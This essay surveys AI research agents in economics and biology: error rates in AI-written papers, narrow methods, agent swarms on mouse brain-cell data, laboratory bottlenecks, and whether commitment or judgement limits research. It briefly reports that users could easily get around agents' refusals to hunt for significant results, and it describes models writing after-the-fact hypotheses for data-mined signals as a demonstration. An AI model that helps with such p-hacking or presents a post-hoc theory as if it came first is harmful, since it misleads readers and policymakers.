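The execution scores look too generous to the AI papers. According to Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), the project's researchers did not know how good the 1,000 papers were until they could automate the checking, because expert reviewers would have cost too much. *The Economist*, quoted in Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026), reports that the checker found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of the severe errors invalidated the main result.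 Gemini had given nearly the same set of papers an average of 3.84 out of 5 for execution, so its scores can't have measured correctness very well.

For comparison, *The Economist* and the company Refine examined 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals and found a grave error in about one in ten. The two exercises used different methods, and only this one included a human reviewer, so the true difference could be smaller. An AI checker can also raise false alarms, but unless most of the 842 severe errors are false alarms, execution is a bigger problem for the AI papers than Li's figures suggest.

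Automatic checking has improved quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested checkers on papers with known errors. The best models caught about 30% of errors eighteen months earlier, five in six by February 2026, and 99% by July. The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error, and checkers miss more when a paper contains several. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they tried. Repeating Li's study with these stronger judges would be fairly cheap and should give a much better estimate of the execution gap, though a judge of ideas would still need some standard other than what journals have published.

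### Better papers in crowded fields

In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) looked for what the AI papers that did well had in common. Machine learning models often perform worse on material unlike their training data. If research agents share this weakness, their papers should be better on topics that economists have already studied heavily.

Zampa collected about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000 and converted them, along with the abstracts of the APE papers, into embeddings. For each paper i, Zampa found the 100 most similar abstracts and calculated

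S = average of exp((sᵢⱼ − 1)/τ),

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between paper i and neighbour j, and τ controls how quickly less similar abstracts stop counting. At τ = 0.1, the main setting, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 counts for 0.37 and one with a similarity of 0.7 counts for only 0.05. A high S therefore means that many existing papers are very close to this one.

Among 928 AI papers, a one-standard-deviation increase in S was associated with a 45-point higher tournament rating (95% confidence interval: 7 to 83). The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 45-point lead gives a 56% chance of winning. The average human paper rated 480 points higher than the average AI paper, so the effect of a crowded topic is modest by comparison. The effect held for all six values of τ that Zampa tried.

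Zampa tested whether this pattern came from the judge, a language model that may prefer familiar topics, rather than from the papers themselves. Such a preference should also raise the ratings of human papers on crowded topics, but those ratings rose by only 11 points per standard deviation, which was not distinguishable from zero. Zampa concludes that the agents probably write better papers where there is more literature to draw on.

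This check includes only 41 human papers, too few to be conclusive. The confidence interval runs from −34 to 56, which includes the 45 points found for AI papers. The difference between the two estimates is about 34 points, with an interval from roughly −25 to 93. On the tournament's more conservative rating, the difference was statistically significant. But all the human papers came from two leading journals, where even papers on unusual topics have survived tough reviewers, so weaker human papers might show the same pattern as the AI ones.

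Even if the judge is not responsible, the cause may be something other than training data. Heavily studied topics also tend to have good public datasets and accepted methods for analysing them, which would help an agent whatever its training. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving agents equally good data on heavily studied and neglected topics and having people judge the papers.

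### When the data and method choose the question

The APE papers are far less varied in method than the human ones. Li found that 74% of the AI papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. Measured by entropy, the AI papers are as varied as if they used about 2.4 methods equally often, compared with 6.4 for the human papers. Randomised trials, in which researchers decide by chance who receives a policy, made up 10% of the human papers and 0.2% of the AI papers.

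Li suggests that this narrowness partly causes the weak ideas. Difference-in-differences needs a policy that some places adopted and others did not, with data from before and after. An agent that expects to use this method will look for such policies, and will seldom ask how an untried policy would work or why a known effect occurs. The large gap in explaining effects fits this account.

Some of the concentration may come from the project rather than the models. APE exists to evaluate policies, its process looks for sudden policy changes, and at least some of the early runs let a user choose the method. The rule about missing data also contributes, because switching questions, though much better than inventing figures, steadily removes those that need a new survey, confidential tax records or a long negotiation with a ministry.

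Faster execution strengthens this pull towards routine questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a routine question is worth 1 unit and takes a person six months, while an important one is worth 8 units and takes two years to get the data and six months to analyse them. Routine questions then yield 2 units a year and the important one 3.2, so the important one is the better choice. If agents can do the analysis in a day, the important question yields 4 units a year, because the data still take two years, while routine questions could yield up to 365. The hundredth routine study is surely worth less than the first, but it would have to be worth very little before the important question became the better choice again.

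People respond to the same incentives, and economists chose questions to suit convenient methods long before AI. But they also have reason to resist those incentives, since a routine paper does little for a career once anyone can produce one. Hall thinks the standard for an impressive paper is already rising. His lab has grown to more than ten research fellows, each directing agents, because he found that people were still essential for ideas and judgement. Agents also help people who have more questions than time, such as Joshua Gans, who spent 2025 clearing a backlog of paper ideas.

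When analysis takes little effort, researchers can even find a result before they choose the question. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Finance Scholarship* (2026), by Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov, deliberately demonstrates this. They searched financial data for signals that predict stock returns, then had a model write papers explaining them. According to Penn State's *AI can mass produce finance research papers indistinguishable human work*, the model wrote 380 papers on 95 signals, four for each signal, each with a different hypothesis. Someone who read only one of these papers would think the theory had come first.

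Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, warns that coding agents make it easy to try many versions of an analysis, which gives researchers more freedom to report only the one they like. If a policy has no effect, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. In Hall's tests, agents usually refused to search for significant results in this way, but users could easily get around the refusal.

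There is a good case for routine questions, however. A government that subsidises bus fares needs to know whether the subsidy works, even if the question isn't original. The tournament and Li's idea judges both reward originality, so neither measures this kind of usefulness. If millions of policies have never been properly evaluated, applying one standard method to many of them could be the best use of a swarm. But the papers would have to be reliable, and most of the first 1,000 contain severe errors. The catalogue entry *Project APE* (2026) quotes the project's warning against using the papers to make policy.

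Agents can also start from questions that people have already judged worth asking. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a model on the data and code behind 4,452 published papers. For 923 of them, about one in five, the model developed an analysis that was not in the original paper but served its aims. Starting from published papers avoids much of the difficulty of finding a question, but keeps the agents close to existing research.

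### Newer models and a one-line topic

The APE papers date from early 2026, and models have improved considerably since. In August the economist Jason Furman built Paperwright. A person types a topic, often in a single line, and Claude does everything else, including choosing the question. *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman, 2026) presents five of its papers. The system records its analysis plan before it has any results, which should make it harder to invent a hypothesis afterwards. Nobody has verified or edited the papers, and five are too few to show whether the idea gap has narrowed.

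One of the papers, from October, is about whether data centres raise electricity prices for nearby households. No convenient list of opening dates existed, so Claude used air pollution permits to date the first data centre in each of 182 US counties. It found no detectable change in household prices over the following six years. Using the permits was resourceful, and the question matters to many people. But the analysis also required data on how much electricity each data centre uses, which public records don't include.

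## Thousands of agents on brain-cell data and the wait for laboratory tests

When economists lack data, their agents usually have to change the question. Biologists can often produce the missing data with an experiment, but they may have to wait weeks for cells or animals to grow. In October 2026 OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research reported that nearly two thousand agents had worked through data on millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The explanations the agents proposed for their findings now need laboratory tests.

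### Disrupting 1,947 genes

The data came from Perturb-seq, a method that disrupts many genes in one tissue and then measures how individual cells respond. Shi, Korshunova and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*, chose 1,947 genes linked to human disease. They injected 74 young mice with viruses carrying guides for CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Each guide targets one gene, so neighbouring neurons in the same brain can lose different genes. Three to four weeks later, the group collected the brains, isolated the nuclei of the neurons that had received guides, and measured which genes were active in each nucleus.

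The resulting atlas covers 7.7 million nuclei, with a median of 1,795 per disrupted gene. The group sorted the cells into 31 broad types, which makes about 60,000 combinations of gene and cell type. About 32,330 of these have more than 50 nuclei.

The individual measurements are noisy. Editing efficiency averaged 46.5% in a test on 15 of the genes, so many cells that received a guide probably kept a working copy of the gene. Only half of the nuclei carried exactly one disruption. Activity fell by an average of 18.1% among the more active target genes. Shi and colleagues think this understates the damage, because their method can also count messages from broken genes.

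To check the atlas, they compared it with published data from mice that lacked one of the same genes. For five genes, the correlation between the two sets of changes ranged from 0.48 to 0.85. But their results for one of these genes, *Mef2c*, had a correlation of only 0.05 with data from stem-cell-derived microglia, the brain's immune cells. A finding in one kind of cell can therefore be useless for another, and it can mislead agents that interpret data by searching the literature.

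Predicting the effect of losing one gene from the effect of losing a related one can also give the wrong direction. *Grin2a* and *Grin2b* encode two parts of the same type of receptor, but in one type of cortical neuron, losing one tended to have the opposite effect to losing the other (a correlation of −0.52).

### Dividing up the interpretation

The agents started from this finished atlas. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that there were 1,946 of them, all running OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the steps in *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026). Agents separately analysed how cells had responded, searched for relevant papers and connected the results with existing knowledge. The system then merged their work into a "reasoning atlas" that links genes, cell responses, earlier studies and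 possible mechanisms.

OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents this as a way to find clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease in minutes instead of months. The researchers estimated how long the work would take a person instead of timing anyone. They assumed a time for each disrupted gene and each paper, and concluded that one person working through them one after another would take several months to a year.

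If all 1,946 agents worked for the full 32 minutes, their work totaled about 1,040 hours, which would have taken a single agent 43 days. Running them in parallel therefore saved up to six weeks. The mice in the atlas were 16 days old at injection and lived another three to four weeks, so raising and testing one batch takes about as long.

Biologists compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which came from the swarm and which from a single agent. They considered novelty, supporting evidence, confidence and priority for further research. In 60 judgements, they preferred the swarm's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with five ties. Judgements of the same pair are not independent, so they provide less evidence than 60 independent judgements would. If the experts always agreed about a pair, the true rate of preference for the swarm could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

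In the largest workload, the swarm cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11, so the experts may have been rewarding thorough reading. Thoroughness is useful, but as EconoTimes points out, a preference for a report doesn't establish that its biology is right. There are so many biology papers that a diligent agent can probably find some support for a link between almost any gene and almost any disease.

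### From a disrupted gene to an experiment

One lead concerns the gene *Dctn1*. Genes for producing cholesterol became more active in cells where CRISPR had disrupted *Dctn1*. The researchers suggest a possible connection between cholesterol transport and neurodegeneration, the gradual loss of neurons.

The idea is plausible. *Dctn1* encodes part of a protein complex that helps a molecular motor carry cargo through the cell. Mutations in the human version cause Perry syndrome, a rare disease that resembles Parkinson's. A cell senses its cholesterol level in one compartment, and if deliveries to that compartment stall, the cell makes more cholesterol even when it has plenty elsewhere.

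However, other explanations would also fit the data. Shi and colleagues found that disrupting *Tsc1* or *Tsc2*, two genes that restrain cell growth, also affects the cholesterol pathway. A change in cholesterol production may be a common response in disturbed neurons, with no special connection to *Dctn1* or transport.

Researchers could test part of this without a laboratory. If stalled transport is the cause, disrupting other genes that serve the same motor should have a similar effect. The atlas already includes at least one such gene, *Pafah1b1*, so an agent could check this in minutes. The result might be unclear, though, because there is less data on the most vulnerable cells. Some types of neuron with a disrupted *Pafah1b1* were unusually rare in the sample, probably because they had died.

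The next step needs a laboratory. A biologist could disrupt *Dctn1* in neurons, stain the cholesterol to see where it collects, and restore the transport to see whether the neurons survive better. On the atlas's schedule, each round in mice would take at least three weeks after injection, about 950 times as long as the agents' whole analysis. Neurodegeneration may take many months to appear.

A treatment would take years longer. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), as of April 2026 no drug that AI had fully discovered or designed had passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. Feedback takes so long that any drug that had finished such a trial by then would have started from much older models, so the lack of successes is weak evidence about what current models can find.

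### A thousand leads and twenty tests

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics and program search, where checking costs almost nothing.

Suppose a swarm produces 1,000 leads, of which 2%, or 20, are true, and a laboratory can test 20. If it picks them at random, it tests

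20 × 0.02 = 0.4

true leads on average. Two times in three, it tests none at all.

Now suppose the laboratory tests the 20 leads with the highest screening scores. The accuracy of the score is the chance that it ranks a random true lead above a random false one. Mule and colleagues measured two of the accuracies in the table, 61% and 77%, on machine learning ideas. Nobody has shown that a score for biological leads would be as accurate. The calculation assumes that scores for true and false leads follow bell curves of equal width, and that a laboratory test detects 80% of true leads and wrongly supports 5% of false ones.

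| Accuracy of the score | True leads among the 20 tested | Correct positive results | False positive results | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random choice) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 61% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 44% |
| 77% | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 73% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 89% |

If the laboratory chose leads at random, three out of four positive results would be false, so it would have to use more of its capacity to repeat the tests that gave them. With a better score, the laboratory tests more true leads and can put more trust in a positive result.

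A wider search helps less and can even do harm. If the swarm produces 10,000 leads instead of 1,000 and 2% are still true, the average number of true leads among the 20 tested rises from 2.9 to 5.4, using a score with 77% accuracy. But once the swarm has proposed the obvious candidates, the remaining ones may be worse. If the extra 9,000 leads include only 20 more true ones, the laboratory tests 1.3 true leads on average, fewer than half as many as with 1,000 leads, because more false leads get a high score by luck. The earlier bell-curve calculation, in which a larger pool always helped, assumed that later ideas were as good on average as the first ones.

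A laboratory can avoid this loss by scoring leads partly on where they came from, for example by giving less credit to leads from a part of the search that has produced little. It needs test results to learn which parts those are, and the results arrive slowly. At four weeks per batch of 20, the laboratory tests 13 batches a year, so the first 1,000 leads take almost four years.

Even a few rounds of results can help. Owkin's *Towards AI Scientists That Learn from the Lab*, the company's account of its own work, reports on agents that chose which genes to disrupt and received experimental results between rounds. The agents found 166% to 185% more genes with an effect than random selection did. In the example, the same improvement would raise the number of true leads from 0.4 to about 1.1. But random selection is a weak baseline, and a comparison with an experienced biologist would be more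 informative.

### Testing many leads at once

The example also assumes that each lead needs its own experiment, but some don't. The atlas covers 1,947 genes, tested together in 74 mice, and PerturbAI says it took a few months to generate. It may already contain the answer when a lead is about whether losing one gene changes another's activity in a particular type of cell.

Pooled experiments of this kind measure gene activity in separate nuclei, so they can't show whether a mouse's memory improves, whether a drug is safe, or which of two mechanisms caused a change. Their results can also be noise. With 32,330 combinations of gene and cell type, testing each once at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 1,600 false positives if there were no real effects. Shi and colleagues corrected for the number of genes they examined, but the atlas is so large that a swarm still has many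 opportunities to build a convincing explanation for a random result.

The most promising arrangement may be for agents to propose leads, a pooled experiment to eliminate most of them, and biologists to test the rest in slower, separate experiments. This only works if the pooled experiment provides new data, because the atlas that suggested a lead can't independently confirm it. PerturbAI has since built private atlases for metabolic disease and ageing, and it plans to search for drug targets with OpenAI.

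### Leads that did reach the laboratory

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a policy essay drawing on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes two cases where laboratory evidence was available. Both involved Co-Scientist, the company's agent system for generating and ranking hypotheses.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Even if Co-Scientist were no better than Peltz at picking drugs, both effective drugs would be among its three about 30% of the time.

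In the other case, the microbiologist José Penadés had spent most of a decade with a team at Imperial College London working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. They had found that genetic material moves between species by acquiring tails from viruses, but had not published this. Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, and within two days it returned five explanations with the correct one ranked first. Having that explanation earlier could have saved the team years of looking in the wrong places. But Penadés could recognise it as correct immediately only because the team had already done the experiments.

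These examples fit the essay's argument that most scientists already have enough ideas and struggle to decide which to pursue. Google DeepMind expects agents to help with that choice, but it also says that agents that stay close to the literature tend towards safe ideas, while those that aim for novelty make more mistakes.

In a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, many scientists reported that catching the mistakes takes time even before anyone runs an experiment. This checking can reveal an invented reference or a gap in the reasoning, but not whether a cell behaves as the hypothesis predicts.

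### More laboratories, and what could limit them

Google DeepMind expects the shortage of laboratory time to get worse, because many scientists already struggle to book facilities. It proposes that existing public laboratories rent bench space or instrument time to people who want to test computational predictions. It also recommends partnerships between AI companies and research institutes. The company has a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it gives independent scientists money and access to Co-Scientist so they can test the resulting hypotheses. In the United States, the government's Genesis Mission is due to connect the Department of Energy's national laboratories with universities and AI companies.

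The more ambitious proposal is to build automated laboratories, where robots run experiments. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of them. Few institutions can afford one alone, so Google DeepMind suggests central facilities that many researchers share, as they already share large instruments at the national laboratories.

Extra laboratory capacity would be valuable. In the example with 1,000 leads and a 77% score, running 200 tests instead of 20 raises the number of true leads tested from 2.9 to about 11. The increase is only about fourfold because the extra tests go to less promising leads. Improving the score to 90% with still only 20 tests gives 6.9, so better judgement can partly substitute for more robots.

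Robots do less to reduce delay. As Google DeepMind acknowledges, cells still need time to grow and chemical reactions need time to finish. A laboratory with a thousand robots can run more four-week experiments at once, but five experiments that each depend on the one before still take 20 weeks. This is the hardest form of Trammell's serial depth to reduce, because the limit comes from biology, and neither better models nor more money will remove much of it. Researchers can sometimes avoid the delay by using a faster substitute, such as cells in a dish, but the *Mef2c* case shows that results from the wrong cells can be badly misleading.

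Automated laboratories also suit only some fields, are expensive to build, and are at an early stage. Someone or something has to notice when an experiment has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Benchmarks built from the clean images in published papers may miss these problems. In the SciUniverse test of a mostly automated laboratory, the best model passed fewer than half of the tasks.

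Designing the experiments is difficult to automate for a related reason. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life-science research, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because a good design is hard both to produce and to verify. OpenAI worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds robot-run laboratories, to find out whether a model could generate hypotheses, design experiments and learn from the results.

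Somebody also has to decide whose leads get tested. Google DeepMind asks what funders should do if agents rank the hypotheses for an entire field and attach very expensive plans for testing them. It doesn't answer the question, and it has an interest in the outcome because it develops Co-Scientist and is investing in automated laboratories. Zitnik would leave the choice of experiments to scientists and have AI keep a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it. Such a record would cost little and would preserve the failed results, which are needed to improve screening scores. But unless laboratory capacity grows, each test of an agent's lead takes time from an experiment that a person wanted to run.

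## Whether long commitment to one problem is the scarce input

A promising lead can occupy a laboratory for years. Some people think that research lacks this kind of commitment far more than it lacks ideas. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many people have any given good idea, or something close to it.
2. Few of them stay with it.
3. Those who stay learn things from the work that show which version of the idea is right.
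4. More ideas therefore add little, because most of them would join the ideas that nobody pursues.

A surplus of ideas doesn't by itself show that long commitment to one problem is the scarce input. Anthropic's researchers say they have more exciting directions than people to pursue them, but a field could also have a surplus because most of its ideas are bad, and then better ideas would help a great deal. The argument depends mostly on the claim about what researchers learn by staying with a problem. If commitment only meant putting in the hours, agents could supply it at $22 an hour, which is what Anthropic's agents cost in April.

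### What commitment consists of

In a human career, commitment usually combines five things:

- Time: the months or years that a problem takes up.
- Persistence: carrying on after attempts fail.
- Understanding: knowledge of the problem that builds up through the work, including the failures.
- Money: enough of it, for long enough, to pay for the work.
- Reputation: the standing that a researcher risks by being publicly tied to one idea.

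Spending a long time on a problem, understanding it and staking a career on it don't always go together. Somebody who repeats the same mistake for ten years puts in time and persistence but gains little understanding. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on about 180,000 known structures. Laboratories had spent decades and several billion dollars working these out, but no single researcher had to stake a career on the whole project.

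An agent's time costs little, and its owner can supply the money. It has no reputation to lose, so it can more easily try something embarrassing, but other people have less reason to take its enthusiasm seriously. Researchers need to test whether an agent can persist with one problem and understand it.

### Darwin and the people who had the idea first

Charles Darwin is the usual example of long commitment to one problem. After reading *On the Origin of Species*, the biologist Thomas Huxley said it was extremely stupid not to have thought of natural selection. The physicist Michael Nielsen said in an April 2026 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel (*Michael Nielsen*) that he thinks animal breeders must have known large parts of the idea for a long time. Darwin saw how central it was to biology, then did the hard work of connecting it with geology and a huge number of examples.

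Other people came closer to the theory of natural selection than the breeders. Patrick Matthew described it in 1831, in an appendix to a book about growing timber for warships, and did little more with it. Darwin had the idea by 1838 and worked on it for two decades, until Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript containing almost the same theory. The Linnean Society heard papers by both men in July 1858, but its president later remarked that the year had brought no striking discovery. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859 and changed biology.

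This is good evidence that an idea can be available and have little effect until somebody makes the case for it, but weaker evidence that many people had the idea. Patel had considered the Roman poet Lucretius a forerunner, but found that Lucretius imagined a single weeding-out of species in the distant past, not a continuing process. Natural selection also needs an enormous amount of time. Geologists such as Charles Lyell persuaded people that the Earth was old enough only in the early nineteenth century, and a Roman could not have overcome that obstacle through persistence. Wallace's independent discovery also suggests that the idea became much easier to have after the geological work and the great collecting voyages.

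Stories like Darwin's are a biased sample, because people mostly tell them about commitments that paid off. The physicist Albert Michelson first tested for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves, in 1881. He was still running experiments on it in the 1920s, long after most physicists had abandoned the idea. Nielsen would like to read biographies of very talented people who narrowly missed success, and suspects they would be more informative.

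It is also hard to tell in advance which kind of commitment one is looking at. Astronomers who trusted Newton's theory proposed an unseen planet to explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and they found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but that planet did not exist, and general relativity later explained the discrepancy. The chemist William Prout suggested in 1815 that every atomic weight was a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him, but about a century later physicists showed that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights.

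Nielsen and Patel conclude that a science has to pursue several research programmes at once, including some that look refuted. Patel suggests that different AI thinkers could start from different biases and develop them separately. A swarm used this way would pursue many lines of work for a long time instead of producing many short proposals. It would have to avoid the convergence that appears when agents see one another's scores.

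### Depth and the equal-odds rule

The interview's main argument against depth is psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's equal-odds rule. As Patel describes it, each work a person releases has about the same chance of being very important, whatever the stage of their career. People therefore do most of their important work when they produce the most.

Suppose each project takes time t and has a probability p(t) of producing something important. A career of length T then yields, on average,

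T × p(t)/t

important works. Longer projects pay only if the chance of success grows faster than the time they take. If a one-month project has a 1% chance, twelve of them yield 0.12 important works a year, so a single year-long project has to have a better than 12% chance to be worth more. The commitment argument amounts to a claim that p(t) stays very low for a long time and then rises steeply, once the researcher understands the problem.

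The equal-odds rule can't settle whether long commitment to one problem is the scarce input. It compares works from different periods of the same career, and most people probably spend similar amounts of time on each work throughout, so it doesn't show what would happen if somebody spent ten times as long on each one.

Nielsen leans towards producing a lot. He mentions the logician Kurt Gödel, who published almost nothing, as a counterexample, but he has also met many brilliant people who are set on one great project and never do anything. He thinks they often want to avoid being judged. But he has also come to think that being stuck may be the most important part of his own work. He learned little from the essays he wrote in a couple of days, but fifteen years later he still remembers some of those that took three months. This supports the claim that staying with a problem builds understanding,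 though remembering an essay is very different from making a discovery.

### A year of papers that were easy to finish

The economist Joshua Gans used AI to cut out much of that time. By his own account, he began by using o1-pro, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to turn an old and not very serious idea into a paper in under an hour. *Economics Letters* published it. He then spent 2025 working through a list of ideas he had never developed, adding new ones as they came. To finish papers as fast as possible, he skipped the usual seminars and discussions with colleagues. He released the papers he was satisfied with and sent them to journals, and he discarded many others.

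Gans produced a lot of working papers that year. Journals below the top tier accepted a few, a few better journals asked for revisions, and several top journals rejected his work. He gives no exact counts, but he calls the attempt to do research at high speed with little human input a failure.

He explains that difficulty used to make him stop and think. When a project became hard, he would ask whether it was worth continuing and drop the less promising ideas. With AI, he reached those points less often and finished more of what he started. For example, he wrote papers about waiting at airports and leaving theatres, and learned that they weren't very significant only when referees told him. The work had still been fairly hard, and he was pleased to have solved the problems. Weak ideas also ended up as extra sections in his better papers because the models could write them so easily.

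Some of the trouble was with correctness. Gans checked the algebra carefully, but using the models led him to attempt more general theories than he normally would. Some of his claims about how people would behave in equilibrium were incomplete, and usually only one referee noticed. He also spent days at a time believing he had a result when he didn't.

Average quality should fall when papers take less work, and the result can still be an improvement. Suppose ten ideas are worth 1 to 10 units, and a researcher finishes every idea worth more than the effort it takes. If a paper takes 6 units of effort, the researcher finishes four papers with an average value of 8.5, and their total value exceeds the total effort by 10. If a paper takes 1 unit, the researcher finishes nine papers with an average value of 6, but the total gain is 45. Gans, though, misjudged the value of his papers, and referees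 did part of the work of finding that out.

His list was also a poor sample of ideas, since some had presumably waited for years because he always preferred something else. And the report covers only one person's experience over one year, mostly with models that are now far out of date.

Gans had plenty of ideas, and AI let him stay with each one to the end, yet the result disappointed him. If finishing were the scarce input, the year should have gone better. He missed having occasions to judge whether to go on. In a later post, he argues that academics who succeed differ from those who don't mainly in how well they predict which paths will work out, not in creativity. This suggests that the bottleneck is research judgement more than commitment. The two are related, however, because the slow parts of his old way of working gave him time to exercise judgement. He now plans to leave every paper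 alone for at least a month before releasing it, and to get more comments from colleagues.

### When cheap exploration helps people stop

An academic writing in Aeon's *What we can't measure about AI* reports nearly the opposite experience. Before using AI, the writer needed two or three weeks of reading and drafting to find out whether a question was worth pursuing. After that much work, the writer was reluctant to drop the question and became cautious about starting new ones. With AI, it takes an afternoon to sketch an argument, find the first serious objections and see whether they are fatal, so dropping a question is easy. The writer now explores far more questions, abandons more of them, and believes the remaining ones are better.

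Both accounts could be right, because the two people used AI at different points. The Aeon writer used it to look for reasons to stop before committing to anything. Gans had usually already decided to write the paper, and AI removed the obstacles that might have changed his mind. If this is the explanation, agents should help most when they are told to look for flaws in an idea early, and do the most harm when they make the idea easy to complete.

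The evidence for the more optimistic account is weaker, though. Gans had been satisfied with some ideas that referees later told him were weak. The Aeon essay's claim that the surviving questions are better is the writer's own opinion, and Gans might well have said the same about his questions halfway through his year.

An afternoon's test will also reject an idea that needs six months of work before it looks promising, a risk the essay's example doesn't show. Prout's hypothesis, for example, would have failed as soon as a model checked it against the atomic weight of chlorine.

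### What happens when researchers move or stay

Larger-scale evidence on human researchers points in two directions. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied millions of papers and patents. For each new paper, they measured how much the journals it cited differed from those the researcher had cited before, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). They called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

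Of the papers that stayed closest to a researcher's earlier work, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those that moved furthest away. This penalty for changing direction appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew people into a new area, which makes it less likely that the penalty exists only because weaker researchers change direction more often.

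This fits the idea that understanding accumulates and doesn't transfer well. But someone could keep citing the same journals without staying with one problem, for example by writing forty unrelated short papers within a field, and never register a pivot. Newcomers may also get fewer citations because they have fewer colleagues who will notice their work. And the penalty is an average, so a few large moves could still be extremely valuable.

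The penalty might be much smaller for AI. A language model is trained on text about every field and doesn't have to give up one to learn another. If people face the penalty mainly because they lack knowledge of the new area, agents could move between problems more easily than any person. But if the cause is a lack of the unwritten knowledge that comes from failed attempts, an agent starting a new problem would be in the same position as a newcomer.

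*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) comes closest to testing long commitment itself. It compares two ways of funding US life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people instead of projects, in five-year terms that it expects to renew at least once, and it tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds a defined project for three to five years and is less forgiving of failure.

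The comparison covered 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 similarly accomplished scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. The researchers weighted the second group to resemble the first and compared how each group's output changed. HHMI funding raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the 1% most cited by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than their least-cited work from before their appointment.

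Having more hits and more flops is consistent with security letting people take risks. We can't tell from the study which part of the security mattered, because HHMI scientists received money, time, freedom and prestige together. HHMI also chose them, and its judges may have seen promise that the weighting didn't capture.

The HHMI scientists also changed direction, moving towards newer topics than before. Long funding seems to have given them the confidence to leave a safe line of work, which is not what one would expect from the argument about staying with one idea. The two studies fit together if changing direction sets scientists back at first and only those with secure funding can wait for the benefits. For research policy, then, the scarce input may be patient funders more than scientists who persist with one problem.

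### Agents with six days and $3,000

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a group led from Princeton University, tested whether agents could make progress on questions that had taken people months. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the central question from a good unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to review what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers know the question extremely well.

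They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when TabPFN, a model for tables of data, is given data unlike the kind it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate credits for running experiments.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
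|---|---|---|
| Authors' overall score (1–6) | 2 | 1 |
| When the agent settled on a direction | After 5 of a planned 42 hours of exploration | After rejecting six approaches within 14 hours |
| Share of the model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References (agent's paper / authors' paper) | 16 / 52 | 36 / 69 |

Both scores are clear rejections, but the agents lacked neither ideas nor technical skill. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents also repaired broken computing equipment and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions about this wrongly expected the agents to get trapped in errors they couldn't resolve.

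The agents failed at the stage in between. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. They then stuck with a much weaker direction for days. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults the human experts found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started a new agent with an empty memory and a different approach, but they rarely did. According to David Africa, one of the human authors, every hypothesis the agent gave up left it with a duller and more limited set.

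So the agents gave up too early on the promising ideas and too late on the poor ones. More persistence would have fixed only the first problem. The good papers had started from similar ideas, which is the best evidence so far that the work done after the idea shows which version of it is right.

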